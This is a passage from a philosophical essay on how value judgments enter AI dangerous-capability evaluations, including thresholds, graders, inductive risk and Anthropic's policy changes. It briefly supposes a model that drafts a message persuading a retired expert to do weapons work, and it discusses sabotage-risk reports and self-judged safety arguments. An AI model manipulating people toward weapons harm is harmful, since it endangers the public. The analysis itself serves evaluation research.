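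Her first reply to Nagel is that someone still has to pick the definition. Scientists could use the one the community accepts, but its members disagree, and any method of resolving their disagreement involves values. Scientists could instead report a separate result for every definition, but nobody can study them all. Psychologists already use at least three for well-being: pleasant feelings, satisfaction with life, and flourishing. Other traditions have defined it as knowledge of God or as a meditative state.

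For AI tests, this reply is much stronger against the choice of test than against the choice of cut-off. An evaluator can publish a model's score without choosing a cut-off, because readers can compare the score with any number they like. But someone has to choose which test to write, and the possibilities are endless. A follower of Nagel can say that this is only a choice of what to study, which everyone agrees values may influence. That is a good answer if the evaluator only reports the score. If she also says that the model has no dangerous capabilities, readers will think she means danger in general, when she means only danger as test T defines it.

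People who use a definition for long enough can forget that someone chose it. A Treasury economist once told a British civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" Alexandrova worries that such remarks give a controversial value judgment the authority of science. The equivalent in AI would be an engineer saying that the VCT is what "dangerous" means.

Holroyd, in *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, accepts part of each position. He thinks scientists should state their conclusions as conditional claims, but doing so doesn't make science value-free. Suppose an economist measures class by asking people which class they belong to, and finds that it correlates strongly with saving. If her conclusion states how she measured class, a later researcher who defines class by occupation is less likely to misuse the result, and someone may think to test whether the correlation also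 holds under that definition. But her choice of definition still reflects her values, such as respect for how people see themselves.

Nagel could accept that last point, since he never denied that scientists' values influence which questions they choose. He and Holroyd may differ mainly about how much "value-free" should cover. Holroyd's practical advice is sound either way, because a regulator who reads "if dangerous capability means a high score in virology" is less likely to assume that the result also covers chemical weapons.

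Alexandrova's second reply is that value judgments recur throughout a study. Psychologists who define well-being as authentic happiness must then decide what makes happiness authentic. Those who study children must distinguish healthy from unhealthy parental involvement. A scientist who left all such questions to philosophers would have to consult them constantly.

Someone marking a model's answers also faces many small decisions. A vague answer might direct the user to exactly the right textbook, or a correct one might leave out a step that most students would know. In a test of dangerous skills, the marker can usually decide how much credit to give by working out what an attacker could do with the answer. The reply therefore seems weaker for these tests than for studies of well-being. It is much stronger for a test of whether a model gives good advice, because the marker has no comparable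 way to decide.

Holroyd discusses a related objection from another philosopher, Ludwig, that the words in a definition also need defining. A sociologist who studies whether religious people have more friends must define "religious" and "friend", and then the contested words in those definitions. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes "grave injury", which also needs a definition. A list of medical diagnoses would be precise enough for most purposes, but someone would have to choose the diagnoses. Holroyd answers that removing some value judgments is worthwhile even if others remain, just as laws against theft are worth having even though they don't prevent every burglary.

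The third reply is that leaving facts to scientists and values to other people wastes what scientists know about values. Psychologists who studied how badly children did in orphanages concluded that attachment to a carer is an essential part of a child's well-being. Researchers who learned what happens to people after a divorce came to see divorce as a chance for personal growth and not only as a loss. In both cases, learning the facts improved the researchers' judgment about what is good for people.

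Much of what biologists could contribute to a danger threshold is factual, such as the stage of a project at which most beginners fail. But a doctor who has treated the survivors of an epidemic may also have learned how bad long-term disability is, and a company that employed her only to mark answers would waste that knowledge. It could instead ask her to help write the threshold. This is consistent with Nagel's distinction between appraising and estimating, because the same person can do both at different times, as long as she says which she is doing.

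### A grader who doesn't know the point

Nagel's scheme works if someone can apply the finished definition without sharing, or even knowing, the values behind it. McDowell doubted that his outsider could do this. A danger threshold is a good test case because companies sometimes give the marking to people or programs that had no part in setting the threshold.

Suppose a company hires a grader and gives her a marking guide, but doesn't tell her what the test is for. She awards one mark for each correct step in a laboratory procedure, and a model crosses the threshold at 80 marks out of 100. On thousands of answers, she is as accurate as the specialists who wrote the guide. Then the company tests a model that, instead of writing a procedure, finds a retired expert and drafts a message that persuades him to do the work. The message contains no laboratory steps, so she gives it zero. Any of the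 specialists would see at once that a novice with this model might not need the procedure.

Alexandrova describes a similar limitation in research on well-being. Psychologists who rely on life-satisfaction questionnaires will miss a person who complains constantly but is doing well. In the same way, if a company defines a dangerous model as one that can help with laboratory steps, it will miss a model that is dangerous because it is persuasive.

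But the grader's mistake is poor evidence for McDowell's view, because she lacked an ordinary fact as well as an evaluative outlook. Nobody had told her that the marks were meant to indicate a person's chance of ending up with a weapon. With that fact, she could have given the message a high mark without knowing why people object to weapons, by reasoning about means to an end as she would for a harmless end.

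She would find a new kind of harm harder to judge. Suppose the guide covers weapons that kill large numbers of people, and a model helps design a weapon that kills nobody but permanently blinds thousands. Even if she knows how likely the weapon is to work, she can't tell whether it belongs with the cases the threshold was meant to cover. To decide that, she needs to know what makes mass deaths so bad, and whether mass blindness is bad enough in a similar way.

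The grader could ask people what they would give up to avoid each outcome. She would then resemble Williams's observer, who understands the evaluative point of a community's concept without accepting it, and so can predict how the community will use the concept. Hare would say that she had only learned more facts about what people want. Thresholds don't settle this disagreement, but the company doesn't need to wait for philosophers to settle it. Either way, the grader needs information about what people value, which a purely descriptive marking guide leaves out.

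So if the outsider is told what a threshold is meant to track, she can extend part of it by working out whether a new kind of help would make a known kind of attack more likely. To work out whether a new kind of harm is severe enough, she has to learn something about values, unless the threshold's writers have already decided.

### Learning danger from labels

A classifier is a program that learns to label new examples from examples that people have already labeled. Suppose experts label 50,000 conversations as dangerous or harmless, and a classifier trained on them matches the experts' labels for about 98% of new conversations. Because the classifier does this without any fear of epidemics, the dangerous conversations might seem to share a feature that can be stated without evaluation, contrary to shapelessness.

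This argument has some merit. A finite set of labels can't determine the right answer for every new conversation, so the classifier must have found some regularity in the text. But that regularity might not be what makes the conversations dangerous. For instance, a classifier might rely on technical vocabulary because most of the dangerous conversations in its training data happened to contain a lot of it. The bias test had a similar problem, since its results turned out to follow reasoning ability.

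The regularity might instead come from the experts. If they all trained at the same institute and think cattle diseases don't matter, the classifier will learn to ignore those diseases. If an outbreak later changes the experts' minds, the classifier will still reflect their old view until someone gives it new labels.

A defender of shapelessness can also accept that the classifier is reliable. Dancy allowed for this when he argued that a network could learn a shapeless concept from examples. Roberts asks what unites the cases, and a formula with a billion numbers might match every case without showing what they have in common. But if the program has no evaluative outlook, its success is still a problem for McDowell, and the main observation that shapelessness was supposed to explain no longer holds.

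Most classifiers are probably not outsiders in McDowell's sense. One built from a language model has already been trained on a vast amount of writing by people who deplore disease and war, so it may have picked up much of their outlook before its training on labels began. A fairer test would use a classifier without that background and exclude a whole kind of case, such as attacks on crops, from its training. Researchers could then compare its performance on those cases with that of people who had only the marking guide and people who also knew why the harm mattered. If it did as well as the informed group, that would count against McDowell's view. If it did no better than the uninformed group, its 98% result probably came from the similarity between the old conversations and the new ones.

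A claim that a model is dangerous because the classifier flagged its answers would still be mixed. The experts would have judged how bad things were when they supplied the labels, so the person running the classifier wouldn't have to.

### Who may set a threshold and who may test for it

The rival accounts of thick concepts lead to different readings of the same threshold and different conclusions about who should do what. The table applies four of them to CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. In the table, "dangerous" means bad in a way that counts in favour of stronger safeguards, even if something else outweighs it, and "novices" means people with basic technical backgrounds.

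| Account | What "the model has crossed CB-1" means |
|---|---|
| Burton | The model is dangerous in virtue of some particular instance of helping novices to make or obtain, and deploy, such weapons. |
| Elstein and Hurka | The model is dangerous, and it gives novices so much help towards such great evils that any model giving that help would be dangerous. |
| Inseparable | The model is dangerous in a specific way, which nobody can fully state as a description plus a verdict. |
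| Pragmatic | The model gives novices a certain amount of help towards a certain amount of damage. The alarm that usually goes with saying so is not part of the meaning. |

The pragmatic reading, which follows Väyrynen's account of "lewd", gives the simplest division of labour. Anyone with the technical skill could run the tests, including someone who thought the subject was overblown. Choosing the threshold would be an ordinary policy decision, and evaluators would have no more right to make it than anyone else. The reading suits a label such as "High" or "CB-1", which a company could replace with "Level 3" without any loss of meaning. It is less convincing for "catastrophic", because without its negative evaluation the word seems to mean little more than "very large", which also describes the effects of a successful vaccine.

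On the inseparable reading, the people who set a threshold can't give testers complete instructions. A tester who meets an unfamiliar case must understand what people fear about these weapons, so a company shouldn't rely on graders who don't know what they are grading for. But a tester can understand the fear without sharing it, just as Williams's observer didn't share the community's values, so someone sceptical about catastrophic risks could be a good tester. This reading also doesn't give technical experts a special right to set thresholds. If the main qualification is understanding what makes an epidemic terrible, someone who has lived through one may be better qualified than a virologist.

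Burton's form separates the description from the evaluation, but it also gives testers a good deal of power. Not every instance of helping a novice makes a model dangerous. For example, a model might help a student slightly by explaining the history of nerve agents or correcting the student's spelling. Which instances count depends on circumstances that the threshold doesn't list, and perhaps no list could cover them. A legislature could decide what kind of help to worry about, but the testers would have to decide which instances of it were bad. Choosing the testers would therefore partly mean choosing values, and a company that tested its own models would be deciding, case by case, how strict its threshold was.

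Elstein and Hurka's form allows a cleaner division, because it assumes that the features that make one model dangerous would make any other model that has them dangerous. The value judgments are in the definition's phrases "so much help" and "such great evils", and the people who set the threshold can make them in advance. They might require at least 50 deaths and an increase of at least five percentage points in novices' chance of success. An independent laboratory could then run the tests without taking a view on either number. This reading also fits the case of the uninformed grader. If she had known what the marks were meant to indicate, she could have extended the threshold to a new kind of help, but she would still have needed to learn something about values to extend it to a new kind of harm.

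The weakness of this approach is that nobody can list every harm in advance. A laboratory told to count deaths will eventually test a model that can help cause something like mass blindness. If the laboratory decides for itself whether that is bad enough, it is setting the threshold. On this view, it should report what the model can do, say that the definition doesn't cover the case, and send the question back to the people who wrote the definition.

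## How developers decide that a threshold has been crossed

A laboratory with a complete definition of a threshold still has to decide how much evidence it needs before saying that a model has crossed it. Suppose the definition settles every question about which harms count, and the laboratory estimates from its tests that a new model has a 10% chance of meeting it. The definition doesn't specify whether a 10% chance is enough.

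Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never makes an empirical hypothesis certain, so a scientist in any field who accepts one has judged that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought the strength required depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. This is the argument from inductive risk, and if it is right, nobody can accept or reject a hypothesis without weighing the consequences of being wrong.

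### The cost of each mistake

A company can err by applying stricter safeguards to a model below the threshold (a false alarm) or by failing to apply them to a model above it (a miss). Let F be how much worse a false alarm is than the right decision would have been, and let M be the same for a miss. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold.

Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, F the loss from applying the safeguards when it hasn't, and M the loss from not applying them when it has. The company's expected loss is (1 − p)F if it applies the safeguards and pM if it doesn't, so applying them is better when (1 − p)F < pM. Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), so the company should apply the safeguards when p > F/(F + M).

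| How many times worse a miss is than a false alarm | Apply safeguards when p is above | Verdict when p is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | don't apply |
| 4 | 20% | don't apply |
| 19 | 5% | apply |
| 99 | 1% | apply |

Two companies can interpret the same evidence correctly and still reach opposite decisions. If both see a 10% probability that a model has crossed a threshold, a company that thinks a miss is 99 times worse than a false alarm should treat the threshold as crossed, while one that thinks a miss is only 4 times worse should not.

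Developers might require different probabilities of danger before adding filters because they count different people's losses, and choosing whose losses to count is a moral judgment. Suppose a company would lose one unit in sales by adding unnecessary filters. If it failed to add filters that were needed, it might lose four units through lawsuits and lost customers, while total losses worldwide might be 99 units. A company that considers only its own losses will add filters when the probability that they are needed is above 20%, and one that considers everybody's losses will add them when it is above 1%.

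But people with identical values can disagree about M too, because it depends on how well the safeguards work. Suppose a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm and the safeguards have drawbacks equivalent to one unit. If the safeguards prevented all of the harm, leaving them off would be 99 units worse than applying them. If they prevented only five units, leaving them off would be only four units worse. The two companies in the table might therefore agree about how bad an attack would be but disagree about whether filters stop attackers, which evidence could settle.

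The rule also assumes that people should minimize their expected losses. Someone who especially wants to avoid rare but enormous losses would apply safeguards at a lower probability.

In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Heather Douglas, the philosopher most responsible for reviving Rudner's argument, allows values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but not to take the place of evidence. Under this rule, a company that fears epidemics may apply safeguards at a probability of 2%, but it may not raise its estimate to 60% out of fear. Nor may a company lower its estimate because it has a launch next week.

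### Jeffrey's reply

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let other people combine the probabilities with their own views about how bad each mistake would be. On this view, an evaluator would report only that a model has, for example, a 10% chance of meeting the threshold. The companies in the table would then make different decisions without the evaluator having taken a side.

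Jeffrey also thought that accepting a hypothesis once and for all would be a mistake, because people use the same hypothesis for different purposes, and no single standard of evidence suits them all. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus might be good enough for vaccinating pets but not for vaccinating children. Likewise, a finding about a model's skill in virology might be good enough for a company deciding whether to add a filter, but not for a government deciding whether to ban the model.

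Rudner had anticipated part of this, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 10%, and so must decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that being 10% confident of something is not the same as accepting a hypothesis about one's confidence. Jeffrey seems right about belief, but publishing a number is an action. An evaluator who publishes 10% might have arrived at 3% after another month of testing, and deciding when to stop testing involves weighing the harm from delay against the harm from error.

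Douglas answers that scientists have to make decisions long before they have a probability to report. Her best-known example is a study in which researchers gave dioxin to rats. Pathologists who later examined the same slides of liver tissue disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting every doubtful slide as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous than counting none of them. Someone who marks a model's answers has to make the same sort of decision about vague ones, and a long evaluation may contain too many thousands of these for the marker to pass every doubt on to the reader.

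Gregor Betz, who defends the value-free ideal, thinks scientists can avoid most of these judgments by hedging. They can calculate the result under each reasonable way of handling the doubtful cases and report the whole range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes close to this. METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models are improving than they used to. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate is a factor of about 2, but it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

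Reporting a range of 1.1 to 2.9 is honest and shows readers how much the estimate depends on the method. But it is much less useful to someone who needs to know whether progress has doubled, since 1.1 is hardly any acceleration and 2.9 is almost a tripling. Jeffrey would still favor reporting the range, because whoever needs a yes or no should be the one to weigh the possible mistakes.

His reply works best when one organisation tests the model and another makes the decision. A company that tests its own models does both, and it usually publishes a verdict instead of a probability. When it reports that a model "may cross" a threshold, readers don't know whether that means a 5% or a 50% chance, so they can't apply their own view of the consequences.

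### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for known weapons. The model's system card describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only ordinary internet resources, while others could also use a version of Opus 4 without safeguards. Graders scored the plans against a detailed rubric. The average score was 25% ± 13 percentage points without the model and 63% ± 13 percentage points with it, or about 2.5 times as high.

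Anthropic had estimated that a model that multiplied the score by 5 or more would bring significant additional risk, and that one that multiplied it by 2.8 or less would bring minimal risk. The result was below both levels, but only slightly below 2.8, and the margins of error were wide. If the true averages were 38% without the model and 50% with it, the model would have multiplied the score by only 1.3. If they were 12% and 76%, the figure would be 6.3. Both averages are unlikely to be off by that much in opposite directions, but the trial could hardly rule out a true figure above 2.8.

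Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4. It said it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In terms of the rule, the company acted as if M were much larger than F. This was easier to justify because the new filters covered a narrow range of subjects, so a false alarm would have inconvenienced some biologists and barely affected most customers. If the only available safeguard had been to cancel the release, the same evidence might not have been enough to justify it.

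The case also shows why inductive risk doesn't depend on thick concepts. "Significant" and "minimal" are evaluative, but Anthropic could have replaced them with a purely descriptive threshold that people could understand without any view about weapons, such as access to the model multiplying the average score of all science graduates by at least 2.8. The trial would still have produced an estimate of 2.5 with a wide margin of error, and Anthropic would still have had to decide whether a fair chance of the true figure being at least 2.8 was enough to treat the threshold as crossed. This problem arises whether or not description can be separated from evaluation.

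This is the converse of Alexandrova's point about mixed claims. A danger threshold can involve values through its wording, the evidence people require to decide it has been crossed, or both. Removing values from one does not remove them from the other.

Lacey can defend impartiality here by distinguishing between holding a claim, which means judging that the evidence settles it, and endorsing a claim, which means judging that the evidence is good enough to act on. He accepts that ethical values have a role in endorsing. On this view, Anthropic held a claim about the scores of the people in its trial and endorsed a further claim about what Opus 4 might do for attackers. The distinction fits the case well because Anthropic published the scores, the margins and the levels of concern, and stated that the main question was still open. Readers who weigh the mistakes differently could use the same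 figures. A bare announcement that Opus 4 had or hadn't crossed the threshold would have been much less useful to them.

### The dispute over Anthropic's new policy

Treating a doubtful case as a crossing was practical for biological weapons, but harder for automated AI research. Until February 2026, Anthropic's first threshold for automated AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised not to rely on such assessments alone, and to also publish a report on sabotage risk for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

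Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the company admitted that its capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Models had come close to a threshold, and evaluators couldn't clearly tell whether they had passed it. In biology, models did so well on quick tests that the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either.

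Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives up on specifying beforehand which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. The company wrote that it could not yet give "highly specific advance detail" about them. A "strong argument" standard replaces the old fixed tiers of safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that, under this standard, developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is.

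In 2025, Anthropic promised to keep risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, explain that this implied pausing development and deployment if the company couldn't make a model safe enough. The new policy dropped the promise, and it only recommends, for the industry as a whole, security strong enough to keep governments from stealing a model. In return, Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of non-binding public goals.

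The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers this a serious loss. He thinks the main purpose of the old tiers was to make the company keep its promises even when that became expensive, or admit that it had broken them. A strong argument doesn't do this, because Anthropic judges its own arguments. "They decide what is a good argument," he writes, and a company that badly wants to convince itself can always do so.

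Inductive risk makes the complaint more precise. A company that chooses its test and standard of evidence in advance has to weigh F against M before it knows what a particular model is worth. If it chooses afterwards, it will be thinking about a finished product and waiting customers, and F will seem larger. It could then make every measurement correctly and still raise the standard of evidence just enough to avoid an unwelcome result. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because nobody wrote down the original standard.

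Mowshowitz also sees a problem with his own position. If companies shouldn't judge their own arguments, someone else must, and a government with that power could use its veto over new models for other purposes. He doesn't claim to have a solution. Anthropic also writes in its policy that third parties are probably the best judges in the long run, so he and Anthropic disagree less about who should eventually decide than about what a company should promise in the meantime.

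Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected people to be upset about the move away from hard commitments, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar promises. Williams and Freund confirm that a footnote contained an escape clause, but add that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and didn't correct people who believed it. The clause is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic broke an unconditional promise, but a poor one to people who made decisions based on that impression.

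Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They reason that if Anthropic couldn't make a model safe enough, its options were to pause and fall behind, keep the promise but use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last because they think being honest about such constraints is better than retaining a commitment that the company won't follow in practice. They still worry that other companies will weaken their policies without adding anything in return, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

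One argument for the new policy is that it lets Anthropic announce on weaker evidence that a model has crossed a high threshold. Under the old policy, such an announcement could have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a motive not to make it. The new policy attaches fewer consequences to the announcement, which lowers F, the harm done by a mistaken one. The argument works only if the announcement still achieves something, such as alerting governments. If little follows from an announcement, failing to make it also does less harm, so M falls along with F and the rule gives no reason to announce a crossing any sooner.

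Anthropic's two reasons for the rewrite also support different changes. Ambiguous evidence is a reason to publish the doubts instead of pretending that a test will give a clear answer. A company can still promise to pause whenever it can't rule out a danger, so ambiguity isn't a reason to give up pausing. Anthropic gave that up because of competition, which would have been just as much of a problem if every threshold had been clear.

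METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's first Risk Report didn't adequately support its own conclusion about automated research, but Anthropic has also disclosed awkward facts in these reports. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company stated in August that its models might give significant uplift to people seeking novel weapons. The models didn't meet its threshold for such weapons, which since May had required a model to substitute for scarce experts. Readers can suspect that the threshold moved just as models were reaching it because Anthropic published both the new wording and the admission about uplift.

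### One threshold, two statements

Through 2026, Anthropic became less certain that its models had not crossed the threshold for automated research. In April, it concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed it, but held this "with less confidence than for any prior model". The main evidence was that Anthropic's staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and didn't think it was close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The company admitted that it was hard to make the basis for this judgment clear to outsiders. In August, it again reported that the threshold had not been met, but SiliconANGLE quotes it as "less confident in this assessment" than before.

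By then the threshold was roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress, with automation plausibly responsible for much of it. The public version of the August report put the speedup at "not yet" a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from the private report's figures.

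METR found it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from these models were low. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

Suppose such a researcher put the probability at 40%, an invented number that fits someone who leans towards "no" but finds "yes" plausible. Under the rule, 40% is enough to declare a crossing if a miss is more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. A company that waits until a crossing is more likely than not treats the two mistakes as equally bad, which is strange for an early warning. A smoke alarm, for example, should go off even when a fire is less likely than not, because missing a fire is much worse than a false alarm.

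Anthropic's caution has some justification, though. If the risk from the July models was low, as METR agreed, a few months' delay in declaring a crossing may have done little harm. The main harm would be lost time to prepare, and how much that matters depends on how fast the acceleration continues.

In November, Anthropic changed its answer. It was about to sell shares to the public, and American companies must first file a prospectus describing the risks to investors. Zinner compares the versions:

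| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. |
| 2 November | This had already happened to it in the past. |
| 10 November | It had determined that it had met the threshold. |

In an earlier amended version, Anthropic had also warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the final version, it explained that it had based the determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. But in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, it wrote that it didn't think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

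These statements can both be true. A single model would meet the threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic thought Mythos 5.2 was not close to doing so. The doubling concerns the trend across models, and the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic may "observe or expect". A forecast about later models can therefore put the company over the threshold even if its newest model does not meet it.

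Zinner gives a good reason for letting forecasts count. Much of the evidence arrives late, because researchers have to build a model before anyone can test it. By the time the scores show a faster trend, the faster research has already happened, so a company that waited for the scores would always act too late. Accepting a forecast means accepting more false alarms in return for fewer misses, so the phrase "observe or expect" already contains a judgment about inductive risk, although both verbs are as descriptive as any in the policy.

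Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, strongly objects to the statement about the model, citing METR's estimate from a few days earlier that progress inside Anthropic had roughly doubled. The estimate alone doesn't refute the statement, because it concerned well-defined tasks, and Lorica notes that METR was tentative in attributing about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But it does make the distinction between the model and the company seem weak, since the models are speeding up the research. Someone who read only the system card would also have misjudged how close Anthropic thought the danger was.

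Errors in the two documents may also have had different consequences. Investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out an important risk, so understating the danger there could have been more expensive for Anthropic than understating it in a system card. Whether this affected the timing is speculation. By Douglas's standard, it could legitimately influence how much evidence the company required before disclosing the risk, but not how likely the company thought the doubling was.

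Outsiders can't easily check the forecast. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included forecasts of how future models would perform. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so even a full release might not have settled the question. According to Zinner, the prospectus didn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. The public received a conclusion without even the probability that Jeffrey's division of labour requires.

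The biological tests of Mythos 5.2 had a similar gap, although Anthropic published far more of the results. Of the 16 participants working on a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 thought they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which technical details mattered.

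Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but describes the method as "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He wants to know what higher number would have changed the answer. Anthropic could answer without claiming more certainty than it has, for instance by announcing before the next trial that a feasibility score of 6 would count as a crossing. People who think missing a real crossing would be far worse than a false alarm could then argue for 4.

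## Whether an evaluation can be objective without being neutral

If Anthropic announced before its next trial that a feasibility score of 6 would count as a crossing, nobody could accuse it of moving the threshold afterwards. Choosing 6 over 4 would still mean weighing one kind of mistake against another, so the verdict would depend on a value judgment. But even people who would have chosen 4 would have more reason to trust that verdict than one reached with no announced standard. Philosophers often call this kind of trustworthiness objectivity, and most of their accounts of it don't require freedom from values.

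### Grounds for trusting a result

People who call a finding objective are telling others to trust it. Douglas (2004), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, distinguishes eight grounds for that trust, all of which come in degrees, and argues that none reduces to another. Some concern contact with the object being studied, others concern bias in one person's reasoning, and the rest concern how a group reaches agreement.

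Researchers have good reason to think they have found something real if they can use it as a tool, or if several independent methods lead to it. To test a model's skill in biology, evaluators could use a multiple-choice exam, a long written task and a trial with novices. If all three indicate that the model gives a lot of help, that is better evidence than any one of them, unless they share a flaw, such as questions that the model saw in training. Evaluators could even establish this way that a model gives "dangerous" help, as long as they meant the same thing by "dangerous" each time.

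For an individual's reasoning, Douglas separates three standards that people often confuse. Detachment means not substituting wishes for evidence. Value freedom is much stricter, since it allows no values in the reasoning at all, even for deciding which errors would be worse. Value neutrality, in her sense, permits values and requires only a balanced position among them. Graders who have to apply a word like "severe" can't be free of values, but they can be detached. Whoever defines the word can also look for a position between people who count only deaths and people who also count lost livelihoods. Balance isn't always desirable, though, and Douglas doesn't think anyone should balance racist values against others.

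A group can reach agreement by following a fixed procedure. Anyone with the answer key to a multiple-choice test will award the same marks, so the score doesn't depend on who grades it. Douglas points out that a fixed procedure removes individual judgment but not values, which remain in the choice of questions and the cut-off. Any grader would have given Claude Mythos 5.1 its score of 0.58 on the VCT, even one who thought the human average was an unreasonable threshold.

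Independent graders who use their own judgment can also agree, and this is stronger evidence because no rule forced them to. But evaluators have to measure the agreement carefully. Suppose two specialists each read the same 200 plans and mark the ones that would cause severe harm. If each marks ten plans and they have none in common, they still agree on 90% of the plans, because there are 180 that neither marked.

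If the specialists had marked the same ten plans, this would show that they can apply "severe" consistently, even if the term is thick, but not that the term is free of values, since they might agree only because they share the same values. A panel of virologists might overlook an economic collapse that an economist would have noticed. Douglas points out that a panel needs some competence to judge at all, but that a very high and uniform standard makes its members more alike.

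Replication has a similar limit. If another laboratory runs the same test on the same model and gets nearly the same score, the score probably wasn't a fluke. But the laboratory has used the same definition of the capability, so its result doesn't show that the definition was a good choice. It would learn more by writing new tasks for the same definition, but it would have to change the definition to find out how much that choice matters.

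Many philosophers would add open criticism, in which people with different assumptions argue until they find the source of their disagreement. Alexandrova thinks this is important but too vague to be enough. Psychologists already have several rival definitions of well-being, yet researchers often choose a measure because it is easy to use or customary in their field, without having to notice the values in it. She also accepts a form of impartiality: once scientists have settled their definitions, methods and standards of evidence, values should play no further part. A test for dangerous capabilities could be impartial in this sense and still rest on a definition of danger that hardly anyone would accept.

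### Imposition and inattention

Alexandrova names two dangers that these kinds of objectivity don't prevent. One is imposition, in which a science includes values that the people it studies have good reason to reject. Her example is a proposal by economists to measure national well-being only by citizens' average balance of positive and negative emotions. Citizens who think it also includes justice or mutual trust could reasonably object.

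Inattention means failing to notice that one is making a value judgment. California's legislators may have been inattentive in SB 53 if they didn't realise that its two limits could imply a price of $20 million for each death or serious injury. Inattention and imposition can occur separately. For example, a company that openly says it will ignore damage to crops isn't inattentive, but farmers could still accuse it of imposition.

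Alexandrova proposes three rules for avoiding these dangers:

1. State the value assumptions in the methods and measures.
2. Check whether the result holds under rival assumptions.
3. If it doesn't, consult the people concerned.

Following the first rule may take only a sentence, but sometimes researchers haven't worked out an assumption to state. Some researchers measure child well-being with an index of infant mortality, vaccination, school attendance and a few other statistics, without saying what child well-being is. A company would make the same mistake if it published a dozen scores under the heading "dangerous capabilities" without saying what danger they were meant to indicate.

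The second rule can prevent a lot of argument. Good measures of child well-being are designed to capture conditions that help children grow up happier, healthier and closer to other people, all of which are good under the main theories of well-being. Measures of national well-being are harder to agree on. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found in 2010 that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being, so whether economic growth makes a nation better off depends on which of these researchers measure.

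### One threshold under six definitions

Suppose a model crosses a danger threshold if the share of novices who can write a workable plan for a severely harmful attack is at least five percentage points higher with access to the model than without it. Evaluators run a trial in which each volunteer writes one plan, with or without the model, and specialists estimate what each attack would do. The figures are invented, and the groups are large enough that sampling error does not matter.

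The evaluators first state their value assumptions. They treat five points as the smallest increase that matters, compare the model with ordinary internet access, and define severe harm as at least 1,000 deaths. They then recalculate the result under other definitions of severe harm.

| What counts as severe harm | Without the model | With the model | Increase (points) | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
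| At least 1,000 deaths | 1% | 4% | 3 | no |
| At least 50 deaths | 4% | 7% | 3 | no |
| At least 1,000 deaths or 1,000 permanent disabilities | 2% | 6% | 4 | no |
| At least 50 deaths or 1,000 permanent disabilities | 5% | 9% | 4 | no |
| At least 1,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage | 3% | 11% | 8 | yes |
| At least 50 deaths or $10 billion in damage | 6% | 14% | 8 | yes |

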